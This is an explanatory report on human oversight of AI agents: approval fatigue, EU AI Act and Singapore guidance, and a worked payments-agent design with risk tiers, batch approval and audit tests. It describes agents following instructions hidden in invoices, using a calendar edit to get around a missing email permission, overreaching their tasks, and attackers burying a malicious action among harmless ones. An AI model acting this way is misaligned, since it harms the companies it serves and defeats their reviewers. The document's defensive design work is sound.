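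A scale that weighs a test weight correctly in the morning and again in the evening was probably accurate in between, and its readings don't depend on what is written on the container. An AI agent's actions can depend on the text it reads. It might pay 50 invoices correctly, follow an attacker's instructions hidden in the next one, and then pay another 50 correctly. Checks at the start and end of the day would find nothing wrong.

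The three conditions in the 1982 guide also save less work with an agent. A tablet process has a few known branches, but an agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so almost every action is a branch. A company that recorded a check at every branch would again be close to approving every action. Also, if how often to check depends on a system's complexity and reliability, a complex system of uncertain reliability needs more checks than a scale.

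The agent can also change without the company's knowledge. A drug manufacturer controls when it replaces a scale, and must then consider what to retest. If a company uses a vendor's AI model over the internet, the vendor may alter the model or its instructions on its own schedule. Drapeau doubts that a company can rely on its earlier tests if it can't see such changes.

FDA's approach is much better suited to the parts of the agent's work that resemble equipment. Software that compares the account number on a payment with the number in the supplier's file does the same thing every time, so a company can test it much as it would test a scale. The agent's choice of which invoice to pay is harder to test this way because it depends on how the model interprets the documents.

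For the rest, Drapeau proposes testing the person and the AI together. His model is the media fill, a rehearsal in which workers run a sterile filling process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug. It tests the room, the equipment and the workers' technique at the same time. A company would qualify a particular reviewer to use a particular version of an AI system for one defined task. To qualify, the reviewer might have to pass a seeded test by spotting an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the task or the reviewer's role changed or the vendor made a significant update.

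Drapeau admits that this is harder than qualifying a factory worker, who can see the process they carry out. A reviewer sees only the AI's finished output, which sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

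## The EU AI Act's two-person rule and guidance for agents

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Nobody may act on a match until two people have verified it. The Act requires much less for other AI systems, and the bodies that have written guidance for AI agents don't ask people to approve every action either.

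### Two people for every match

Under Article 14(5) of the Act, an organisation may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two natural persons have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. A natural person is a human being, so neither the system nor a second AI model can be one of the two. This corresponds to the strictest way of counting in the earlier £40,000 payment example, which requires two humans in addition to the agent.

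The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person, according to Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two verifiers may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the system's operator. The operator counts only if they verify the match, so under an equivalent rule for payments, a clerk who launched an agent and never looked at the transfer would not count.

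The rule applies only when someone acts on a match, so staff can ignore a doubtful match without a second opinion. It also requires the people confirming a match to have authority, so a guard who has to confirm whatever the control room sends probably shouldn't count.

The hardest word to interpret is "separately", which Article 14 doesn't explain. It most naturally means that each person compares the images and reaches their own conclusion. The Sydney nurses had a similar instruction but usually primed each other. A guard who asks "That's him, isn't it?" primes the second verifier in the same way. The system's provider could prevent some of this by hiding the first person's answer until the second has decided. Under Article 14(3), the provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to implement.

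### The exception and the new date

Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Article 14 still requires general human oversight of exempt systems, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm each match.

There is a practical case for an exception, since police looking for a missing child may not have time to find a second trained verifier. NIST similarly cautions about dual authorisation in emergencies. But the EU's exception isn't limited to urgent cases, and it covers the fields where a wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

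The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with amendments that took effect six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, which includes remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Providers that follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards would be a good place to define a separate check.

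### A camera system with 200 matches a day

Suppose a football stadium may lawfully use cameras to look for banned supporters, and the system returns 200 matches a day. Of these, 40 are right and 160 are wrong. Each verifier takes two minutes to compare the images, wrongly confirms 10% of the wrong matches and wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones. (All of these figures are invented.)

If both verifiers check every match, they need 800 minutes, or about 13 hours. But the stadium can act on a match only if both confirm it, so one rejection is enough to drop it. The first verifier confirms 52 matches, 36 correctly and 16 wrongly. The second needs to check only those 52, which cuts the total to 504 minutes, or about eight and a half hours.

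With one verifier, the stadium would stop 16 innocent people a day. With two whose mistakes are unrelated, it would stop one or two. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, as the nurses' misses did in the 2026 trial, the joint-miss formula gives 160 × (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), or about nine. The true figure could be higher, because both verifiers see the same images and a lookalike can fool them both. Adding the second verifier would also reduce the number of banned supporters found from 36 of 40 to about 32, if the verifiers' mistakes are unrelated.

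The shorter procedure has a flaw, since the second verifier knows that a colleague has already confirmed every match in the queue. The stadium could mix in 50 of the rejected matches without labelling them. This would take another 100 minutes but also show how often the second verifier confirms a match that the first rejected.

Two people can verify each match because there are only 200 and most should be rejected. The verifiers refuse matches so often that they are unlikely to get out of the habit. By contrast, only one in 200 of the agent's 5,000 daily actions should have been refused, and having two people spend two minutes each on every action would take 333 person-hours a day.

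### The general duty of oversight

For all high-risk systems, Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable the people in charge, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. The provider must likewise enable them to disregard, override or reverse that output and to stop the system safely.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This safeguard is weak by itself, because a provider could put a warning in the manual without anyone measuring whether it helps reviewers catch more mistakes. But Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably argue that an approval screen fails this test if reviewers routinely approve actions without checking them.

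The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action of an agent. Article 14 covers an agent only if it counts as a high-risk system. An agent that screens job applicants probably does, while one that pays suppliers' invoices probably doesn't. Even for high-risk systems, the oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The duty to provide a stop button also makes most sense for a system that runs without waiting for permission at each step.

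The Act may still require approval of some actions in practice. Under Article 14(4), a person must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". A person can easily disregard a recommendation, but nobody can disregard or reverse an agent's deletion of the only copy of a file. A provider of a high-risk agent could preserve that ability by making the agent ask for approval before it does anything irreversible. This is an interpretation, and neither the article nor the recital states it explicitly for agents.

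### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", which include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and user-defined limits. It also recommends automatic monitoring between checkpoints. The framework isn't binding, and a note by the law firm CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, describes it as a best-practice guide.

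IMDA's advice is ambiguous for a company whose agent makes payments. It gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action, which suggests that someone should approve every payment. Elsewhere it describes people approving only payments above a set amount. Depending on which approach the company follows, its staff could have five payments a day to approve or 500.

IMDA advises keeping requests short and making the risk clear. For complex decisions, it suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan rather than just accept or reject it. It also suggests asking reviewers for a written reason before they decide on a high-risk action. The hospital evidence gives little support for this last idea, since prescribers who had to justify overriding a drug alert often entered something useless.

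IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the approval system fails, no supervisor is available, or the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. This is sensible for payments, but less so for a security agent trying to cut off an intruder.

The framework includes the permission settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project or for that command. This is odd, because a command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates with a monitor that prompts the user again when an approved kind of command looks suspicious, such as when a command that used to fetch a web page now also writes a file.

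Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a different approach for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a set of employee records, rules for expenses and a maximum total. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The director approves the whole payroll in one decision but does so alone, so the arrangement as described isn't dual control.

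### Other guidance

Singapore also brought together AI researchers, company staff and officials in May 2026. The resulting non-binding statement, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people can't approve each action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen based on risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring and batch review.

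The contributors would also let organisations relax approval as an agent proves reliable. That would put people's time to better use, since reviewers rarely find anything wrong with a reliable agent's work. But a good record on ordinary invoices is little evidence that the agent would resist hidden instructions, so the organisation should test that separately before removing a checkpoint.

The advice for American brokers is less specific. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers AI agents for the first time. The risks it lists include agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. FINRA mainly suggests monitoring. For generative AI in general, this includes logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and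 having people check regularly for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists measures for agents that firms "may want to consider", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The report creates no new rules, but FINRA's examiners will look at how firms manage AI, according to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*. FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply, so a broker can get into trouble over an unsupervised agent even though the advice is optional.

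| Source of the rule or advice | What people have to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people verify each match before anyone acts on it | Yes, from December 2027, with exceptions |
| AI Act, other high-risk systems | Oversee the system in proportion to its risk | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| IMDA | Approve actions at checkpoints and monitor the rest | No |
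| Singapore expert meeting, May 2026 | Approve actions at chosen points, review batches and monitor | No |
| FINRA | Monitor, with some human review | No, but existing supervision rules are |

The binding rules for drug manufacturing and stock trading don't require two people to approve every action of a machine either.

### What AI companies told the US government

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked how organisations should secure AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies. Several companies, including the software firms ServiceNow and Intuit, wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes.

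Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. This would shorten the queue, but reviewers would not see a seemingly minor action that the agent was confidently wrong about.

Anthropic (2026) calls approval fatigue "consent fatigue" and sees it as a risk when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. In its reply, it called per-action approval "an important backstop" but wanted oversight to shift towards reviewing plans, having the agent ask when it is unsure, and flagging irreversible actions. It also argued that people who had to approve every action "might as well do the task directly".

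Anthropic supports this with data on how people use Claude Code. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversee the agent differently, not less. That may be true for misunderstandings, which a user can notice while the agent works. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users stop, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted data.

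One of Anthropic's own examples shows a weakness in checkpoints. An agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A company that requires approval for "sending communications" would probably not have thought to include calendar edits. Per-action approval would at least show the edit to a person, who might easily click "allow" anyway.

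*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) republishes, with light changes, a reply by the AI company Perplexity. Like Anthropic, Perplexity warns of approval fatigue. It proposes that users set a risk level above which the agent must ask for approval, and that the agent periodically summarize what it has done. It also suggests that agents learn from users' past approvals, which is risky because an agent that learns from someone who clicks "allow" by reflex will learn to stop asking.

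The first proposal is less reliable if the agent estimates the risk itself, because hidden instructions that cause it to make a payment may also cause it to rate the payment as safe. Li and colleagues would therefore add limits in ordinary software that apply whatever the model outputs, such as a list of permitted tools or a cap on the number of payments.

All three companies sell agents and have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but evidence from hospitals and security teams supports their claims about fatigue. None proposed removing people from high-stakes decisions.

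NIST plans to use the replies to write voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Lam expect that a published NIST standard would soon become hard to ignore, because courts would use it to judge whether a company had been negligent, and insurers and government buyers would adopt it. The electronic-signature company Docusign described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. Under such a standard, the customer might have to explain to a court or an insurer why nobody had to approve the renewal.

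## Risk tiers and batch approval: a payments agent worked through

Most guidance for AI agents recommends human approval for risky actions and monitoring for the rest, but leaves each company to decide which actions are risky. Suppose the company with the £40,000 invoice gives its accounts-payable work to an agent. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders, updates records and prepares payments, taking 5,000 actions a day. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

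### Sorting the actions

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three tiers based on impact and reversibility (*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*). The agent takes low-risk actions alone, takes medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed, and waits for approval before high-risk ones. Notifying an operator is little use for a payment, because the money may be gone before anyone reads the notice. The company in this example therefore uses batch approval for its middle tier. It also adds a tier of forbidden actions, as Podala Narasimha (2026) does in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for agents that manage computer clusters.

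The company asks four questions about each kind of action:

- Can staff undo it, and how quickly?
- How much money could the company lose?
- Does the money or information go to someone the company already deals with?
- How many later actions does it affect?

The last question is about reach. Changing a supplier's account number moves no money, but it redirects every later payment to that supplier.

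An action goes into the strictest tier that any of the answers requires. A £50 payment to a new supplier therefore needs two people, even though the amount is small. Any action that the rules don't cover also needs two people.

| Tier | Typical actions | Number a day | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic with a log | Reading invoices, matching them to orders, drafting ledger entries that staff can reverse | 4,600 | Software, and people sample the log later |
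| Batch approval | Payments under £10,000 to established suppliers with unchanged account numbers | 360, in 12 batches of 30 | Two people, once per batch |
| Two-person approval | Larger payments, first payments to a supplier, changes to account numbers | 40 | Two people, for each action |
| Forbidden | Changing the tier rules, approving payments, deleting log entries | 0 | Nobody, because the agent lacks permission |

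Both approvers are human, and neither is the clerk who launched the agent. This is the strictest way of counting the two people.

Stripe, a payments company, already sells something similar. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, administrators can block an action outright or require approval based on the amount, who is asking, or how many requests arrive in a given time. By default, an agent needs approval for six kinds of action, including refunds and payouts. But only one person has to approve, and Stripe treats the agent as independent of the account's administrator. That makes sense for a business with one owner, who has nobody else to ask. In a larger company, an employee who both directs the agent and reviews its requests could complete a payment alone.

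Ordinary software should assign the tiers, not the agent, at a point that every action has to pass through.

### Eleven hours instead of 83

Each reviewer spends five minutes on a batch and three minutes on a single action. With 12 batches and 40 single actions a day, each reviewer spends 12 × 5 + 40 × 3 = 180 minutes, so the two together spend six person-hours. Someone later examines 300 of the 4,600 automatic actions at one minute each, which adds five hours. The total is 11 person-hours a day, compared with 83 if two people review every action.

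Part of this saving comes from reviewers looking less closely. Five minutes for 30 payments is ten seconds per payment, a third of the time in the 83-hour calculation. Nobody can find and read an invoice in ten seconds, so software has to compare each account number with the supplier file, match each invoice to its order, and check that the invoice hasn't already been paid. The reviewers then look for things that are harder to write a rule for, such as a cleaning firm that usually charges £400 and has now charged £6,000.

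If the reviewers instead spent 30 seconds on every payment in the batches, the total would rise from 11 hours to 15. That is still manageable, and probably worthwhile until the company has tested the software's checks.

Batches can make an unusual payment easier to notice if the other 29 are alike. The software should therefore group payments of the same kind and put those that differ most from the supplier's usual amount at the top. The agent shouldn't choose the groups, because an attacker who controlled it could hide a bad payment among others that look like it. People may also question a larger piece of work more readily, since Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual commands. But this may not apply to payments, because a reviewer may care less about the twelfth batch of invoices than a user does about a plan.

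Having one person approve the batches would save only an hour a day. It would also let a single employee release 30 payments at once, so the company keeps both reviewers.

### What two people agree to when they approve a batch

Suppose a batch contains 30 payments totalling £41,380. The two approvals should cover a fixed record that contains:

- the account number of every recipient, as well as the name
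- the amount of each payment and the invoice it settles
- the total, which may not exceed £60,000
- the time at which the approval expires, in this case 6 p.m. that day.

The record has to include the account numbers. If the batch contained only "pay supplier 1182 £2,140", the payment system would look up the account number when it sent the money. Anyone who changed the supplier file between approval and payment could then redirect the £2,140 without altering the batch.

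To detect changes, the software calculates a hash of the record, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one digit. The approvals apply only to that hash. The payment system, which the agent can't modify, calculates the hash again just before paying and refuses the batch if the two don't match. After any change to an approved batch, even a harmless correction, both reviewers must approve it again.

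This rule could discourage reviewers from objecting, because objecting makes more work for both. The company can reduce the problem by letting either reviewer strike out a payment before the approvals are final. The software then moves that payment to the single-action queue and shows both reviewers the new total.

Approval requests need to expire quickly because circumstances change. At Stripe, a request expires after 14 days if nobody decides. That is a long time for an invoice, because a colleague may have paid it another way by then. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to another reviewer or using a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is not to pay, though this risks a late fee.

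AWS also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. The reasoning helps if a request is puzzling, but it could prime reviewers as the emails did at Citibank. This company first shows the invoice, the order and the supplier's payment history, and shows the agent's explanation only if a reviewer opens it.

The company can also use the limits to work out how much it could lose. If both reviewers approve a batch that is entirely fraudulent, the loss is at most £60,000. If they do this all day, the loss is at most £720,000. A company that couldn't survive such a loss needs a lower daily limit, however good its reviewers are.

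### A legal model from EU payments

EU law already combines batch approval with lighter checks for some payments. When a customer pays online, the bank or other payment provider must normally carry out strong customer authentication. The customer proves who they are with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This isn't dual control, because one person supplies all the proof, but the rules do define what an approval covers and when a provider may skip it.

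*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) has applied since September 2019. Under Article 5, the payment provider must show the customer the amount and the payee. The customer's authentication produces a code that works only for that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

For a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and to "the specified payees". On a literal reading, the code would still be valid if someone swapped the amounts in a batch that pays £8,000 to one supplier and £200 to another, because the total and the payees would stay the same. The regulation separately requires providers to protect the integrity of payment details during authentication, which may prevent this. The company's own rule is still safer because its hash covers every line.

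The regulation also lets providers skip authentication for several kinds of payment. Four of these exemptions have useful counterparts for the agent.

| EU exemption | Main condition | Counterpart for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | Up to €30 each, with a limit on their running total or number | Limits on running totals as well as on single payments |
| Trusted payees | The customer authenticates every change to the list of payees | Two people approve every change to a supplier's account number |
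| Recurring payments | Same amount and payee, and the customer authenticates the first | Two people approve the office rent once |
| Low-risk payments | Up to €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | Fewer checks only while the measured error rate stays low |

For small payments, the provider can apply either of two cumulative tests. The customer's earlier payments since the last authentication must either total no more than €100 or number no more than five in a row. Under the €100 test, a thief could make four payments of €30 without authentication, but the fifth would require it because the first four total €120.

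The trusted-payee exemption has no limit on the amount. That is too generous for this agent, because a genuine supplier can send a wrong invoice. The company therefore keeps its £10,000 limit even for suppliers it has paid for years.

### Exemptions that a provider can lose

The exemption for low-risk payments is the most useful model, because a provider must keep meeting conditions to use it. The provider must score each payment's risk in real time and check for warning signs such as unusual spending or malware. It must also keep its fraud rate within a limit that depends on the payment's size. For bank transfers, it may exempt payments of up to €500 if its fraud rate is no more than 0.005%, up to €250 at 0.01%, and up to €100 at 0.015%. A provider with a rate of 0.008% could therefore exempt a €200 transfer but not a €400 one.

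The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments over 90 days divided by the value of all payments of that type, including those that customers authenticated. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. A provider that exceeds its limit must tell the regulator immediately. If its rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption in that range. It can start again once the rate has been within the limit for a quarter. Auditors must examine the method and the figures every year.

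The company could treat its agent the same way. If the later samples show too many mistakes in one kind of automatic action, the company would move that kind to batch approval until the results improve. Two quarters would be far too long to wait, since the agent takes over 600,000 actions in that time. After a serious mistake, the company should move that kind of action to a stricter tier the same day.

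The percentages don't transfer well to one company. If the agent pays out £45 million in a quarter, a single misdirected payment of £8,000 would give a rate of about 0.018%, above even the most lenient limit for bank transfers. A large bank's rate is averaged over millions of payments, while this company's rate would jump with every mistake. The company would do better to count the mistakes in its samples, including those that lose no money. It also can't rely on complaints, because a missing payment usually leads to a phone call but a wrong ledger entry may not.

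The regulation governs payment providers, so none of this binds the company when it designs its internal approvals. It also allows providers to skip strong customer authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure.

These rules still apply, but the EU is preparing a new Payment Services Regulation to replace them. The EU's governments adopted their position on it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before the second half of 2028. The regulation will cover strong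 customer authentication. PwC Legal expects most of the detailed technical standards 12 to 18 months after it enters into force, and the thresholds could change then.

One of its new rules is worth copying now. Customers will be able to set their own spending limits, and an increase made by app or phone will take effect only after a delay, normally four hours. Customers can switch the delay off, but that change is also delayed. If an employee raises the agent's £10,000 limit because of a convincing phone call, four hours may be enough for a colleague to notice. As another safeguard, Stripe lets administrators require approval for changes to the approval rules themselves.

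### A simulation of a tired reviewer

The tiers are based on the assumption that people review requests better when they see fewer of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested that idea in a simulation. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as needing approval or a block. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest proceeded without review.

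In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for a set number of requests. After that, each request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

| Requests before fatigue begins | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
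|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was less safe in all three cases. But this follows largely from the fatigue curve, which Turan says he assumed rather than measured. If the reviewer never tired, no harmful action would get through when everything was sent for review. Anthropic's testers got worse over a long session, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so their curve would look very different.

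The safest share also shouldn't be a target. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's model were dangerous, compared with 25 of 5,000 in the earlier example, so it isn't surprising that sending most of them to a person was safest.

An attacker can exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of this attack, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When the system sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 the lower rate gave no more protection than the higher one. An accounts-payable team is exposed to this kind of attack because anyone can send it invoices.

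Turan also had an AI model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these three did, but the company should still write down its tier rules instead of leaving each reviewer to decide what counts as risky.

### An experiment with people's own rules

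Written rules help only if they decide whether an action is allowed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment from August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

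One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to people for approval, including all seven that went too far. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

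| Group | People | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model decided what to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

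This result is evidence against the idea that a shorter queue makes people more careful. The people with standing rules saw about 40% fewer requests than those who reviewed every one, yet they approved a larger share of the bad ones. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people had set "never" rules and so didn't see those requests. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the total share blocked includes everything those rules stopped. People may have felt that their rules had already done the screening. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

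The experiment is weaker evidence about fatigue, because the whole session took about 11 minutes. The participants also had nothing at stake, and some of the overreach was harmless or even welcome. All 31 people with standing rules who were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm a flight said yes. After random assignment ended, the researchers added more participants to the standing-rules group only, but the result was similar without them.

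The company should therefore make as many decisions as possible in advance. All the assistant's attempts to access private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate access. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". The company's forbidden tier is equivalent to "never", and it should contain every action that the agent has no good reason to take. For the remaining requests, reviewers need a written reason for refusal, such as "refuse if the supplier hasn't confirmed the new account number by phone". Otherwise they are likely to do what the participants did.

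The paper also suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known recipient while still asking about new ones. The company's batch tier is similarly narrow, because it depends on the supplier and the amount rather than on "spending money" in general.

### Splitting a large payment

The five £8,000 payments in the earlier example would all qualify for batch approval. They could land in five different batches, where neither reviewer would notice a pattern. This could happen by accident if a supplier sent five invoices.

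The company therefore needs a running total for each supplier, as in the EU's rule for small payments. Once payments to a supplier pass £10,000 in any 30 days, the next one requires two-person approval. The 30 days should be a moving period, because if the total reset each calendar month, the agent could pay £9,900 on 31 March and another £9,900 on 1 April.

This will catch many honest suppliers who send frequent invoices. If 50 of them exceed the limit on a typical day, the single-action queue more than doubles. The company can set higher limits for particular suppliers, based on what it normally pays them, with two people approving each exception. A fraudster who controls several suppliers could still stay below each supplier's limit, which is one reason to limit the daily total as well.

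### Actions in the wrong tier

Sorting rules misclassify some actions, and one that lands in the automatic tier by mistake may never reach a person. If 1% of the 4,600 automatic actions belonged in a higher tier, 46 a day would be in the wrong place, more than all the actions the reviewers see individually. The later sample of 300 would contain about three of them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives an idea of how well an AI model can do the sorting. The model judged what each software tool could do from its name and description. In simulations of a "never" rule for each kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending the cases it was unsure about to a person reduced this to 11%, but the model was often wrong without being unsure. It also gave five of ten difficult tools different labels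 when asked again.

These were deliberately difficult tools, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use. But the method is also limited because one tool can do both harmless and dangerous things. A tool called "update supplier" might correct a postcode or replace an account number. Rules for a payments agent should depend on which field the agent is trying to change, which ordinary software can check reliably. An AI model is still useful as an extra check that can move an action to a stricter tier but never to a looser one.

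### Harm that builds up across tiers

A series of actions can be harmful even if each one is in a sensible tier. Suppose a fraudster emails the company as one of its suppliers and gives a new phone number. The agent updates the contact details automatically, since the change seems harmless and is easy to reverse. A week later, the fraudster sends a new account number. This change needs approval from two people, who phone the supplier to check, as they should. But the number on file is now the fraudster's, and the fraudster confirms the change. The next invoice goes through in a batch because the software finds that its account number matches the one on file.

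The company's mistake was putting phone numbers in the automatic tier. Reviewers rely on the phone number to check an account number, so both need the same protection. The company can list everything else that the reviewers and the software depend on, and move changes to any of it into the two-person tier. It should also wait, perhaps 90 days, before allowing payments to a changed account number into a batch.

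No company will think of every combination in advance. A request to change an account number should therefore show recent changes to the same supplier's record, whatever their tier. Linked evidence like this helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study. Podala Narasimha proposes budgets for each period and automatic cut-offs after repeated failures. These can stop an agent that keeps making the same mistake, but the fraud in this example needs only three actions.

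### Tiers that happen to suit the staff

The numbers in this example are suspiciously convenient, because the two reviewers each spend only three hours a day reviewing and have time left for other work. A real company could easily get such numbers by starting with the three hours and choosing its limits to fit, much as U.S. Bank set its number of alerts to suit the investigators it had.

The company should instead set the tiers according to possible harm before counting the actions. If 120 actions a day need two-person approval rather than 40, each reviewer needs seven hours rather than three. The company can then train more reviewers or pay some suppliers later. It shouldn't raise the £10,000 limit unless it has evidence that payments above that amount are safe.

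That seems to conflict with Turan's simulation, in which the safest number of requests depends on how many the reviewer can handle, because his model can only send each action to the reviewer now or let it through. A payments agent can also wait. If the reviewers can handle 40 single actions properly, the forty-first can stay in the queue until the next morning, and the agent can stop preparing more. Monitoring the queue's length, as AWS recommends, would show when this happens too often and expose an attacker who floods the company with odd invoices to wear the reviewers down.

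A security agent often can't wait, so a company that uses one would need reviewers on call or limits tight enough that it can accept the consequences of a mistake.

To test the limit, the reviewers could take 20 payments between £8,000 and £10,000 from the batches each week and examine them as thoroughly as those they review individually. This would take each reviewer an hour. If they find more problems than in payments just above £10,000, the limit does little to separate risky payments from safe ones.

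## What auditors would accept instead

Under the payments company's tiers, its two reviewers make 52 decisions a day, while the agent takes 5,000 actions. An auditor will find no approval for the 4,600 automatic actions and will want other proof that they were proper.

If the company is listed in the United States, its auditor must follow *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. The standard covers only controls that could affect the accounts materially (enough to matter to investors). At a large company, a stolen £60,000 batch may be too small to count, and a leaked customer list may never appear in the accounts. A clean audit opinion therefore covers only some of the harm an agent can do.

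### Design, then operation

The auditor first tests the control's design by asking whether it would prevent or catch a material error or fraud if competent people carried it out as written. This usually involves following one transaction from start to finish, which is called a walkthrough. At this company, the auditor might take a £12,000 invoice, watch the software send it to the two-person queue, and ask the reviewers what would make them refuse it. Letting the agent change suppliers' phone numbers by itself, as in the earlier fraud, would be a design fault that careful reviewing couldn't fix.

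The auditor then tests operating effectiveness, which includes whether the people performing the control have the necessary authority and competence. AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide, from least to most: asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking people is not enough by itself.

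### What a sign-off proves

Reading a sign-off counts as inspecting a document, so it ranks fairly high as audit evidence. But an auditor who inspects 60 approved batches learns only that two authorised accounts approved each one before the money left, not whether anyone opened an invoice. Citibank's three approvals of the Revlon payment would have passed this inspection.

Performing the control again gives limited evidence that the reviewer checked the requests. Suppose the auditor compares all 30 payments in a batch with their invoices, finds them correct and agrees with the approval. A reviewer who approved the batch without reading it would have reached the same answer. Similarly, under AS 2201, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just because the accounts contain no errors, and must test the control directly. The most direct evidence about a reviewer comes from how they handled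 requests that should have been refused.

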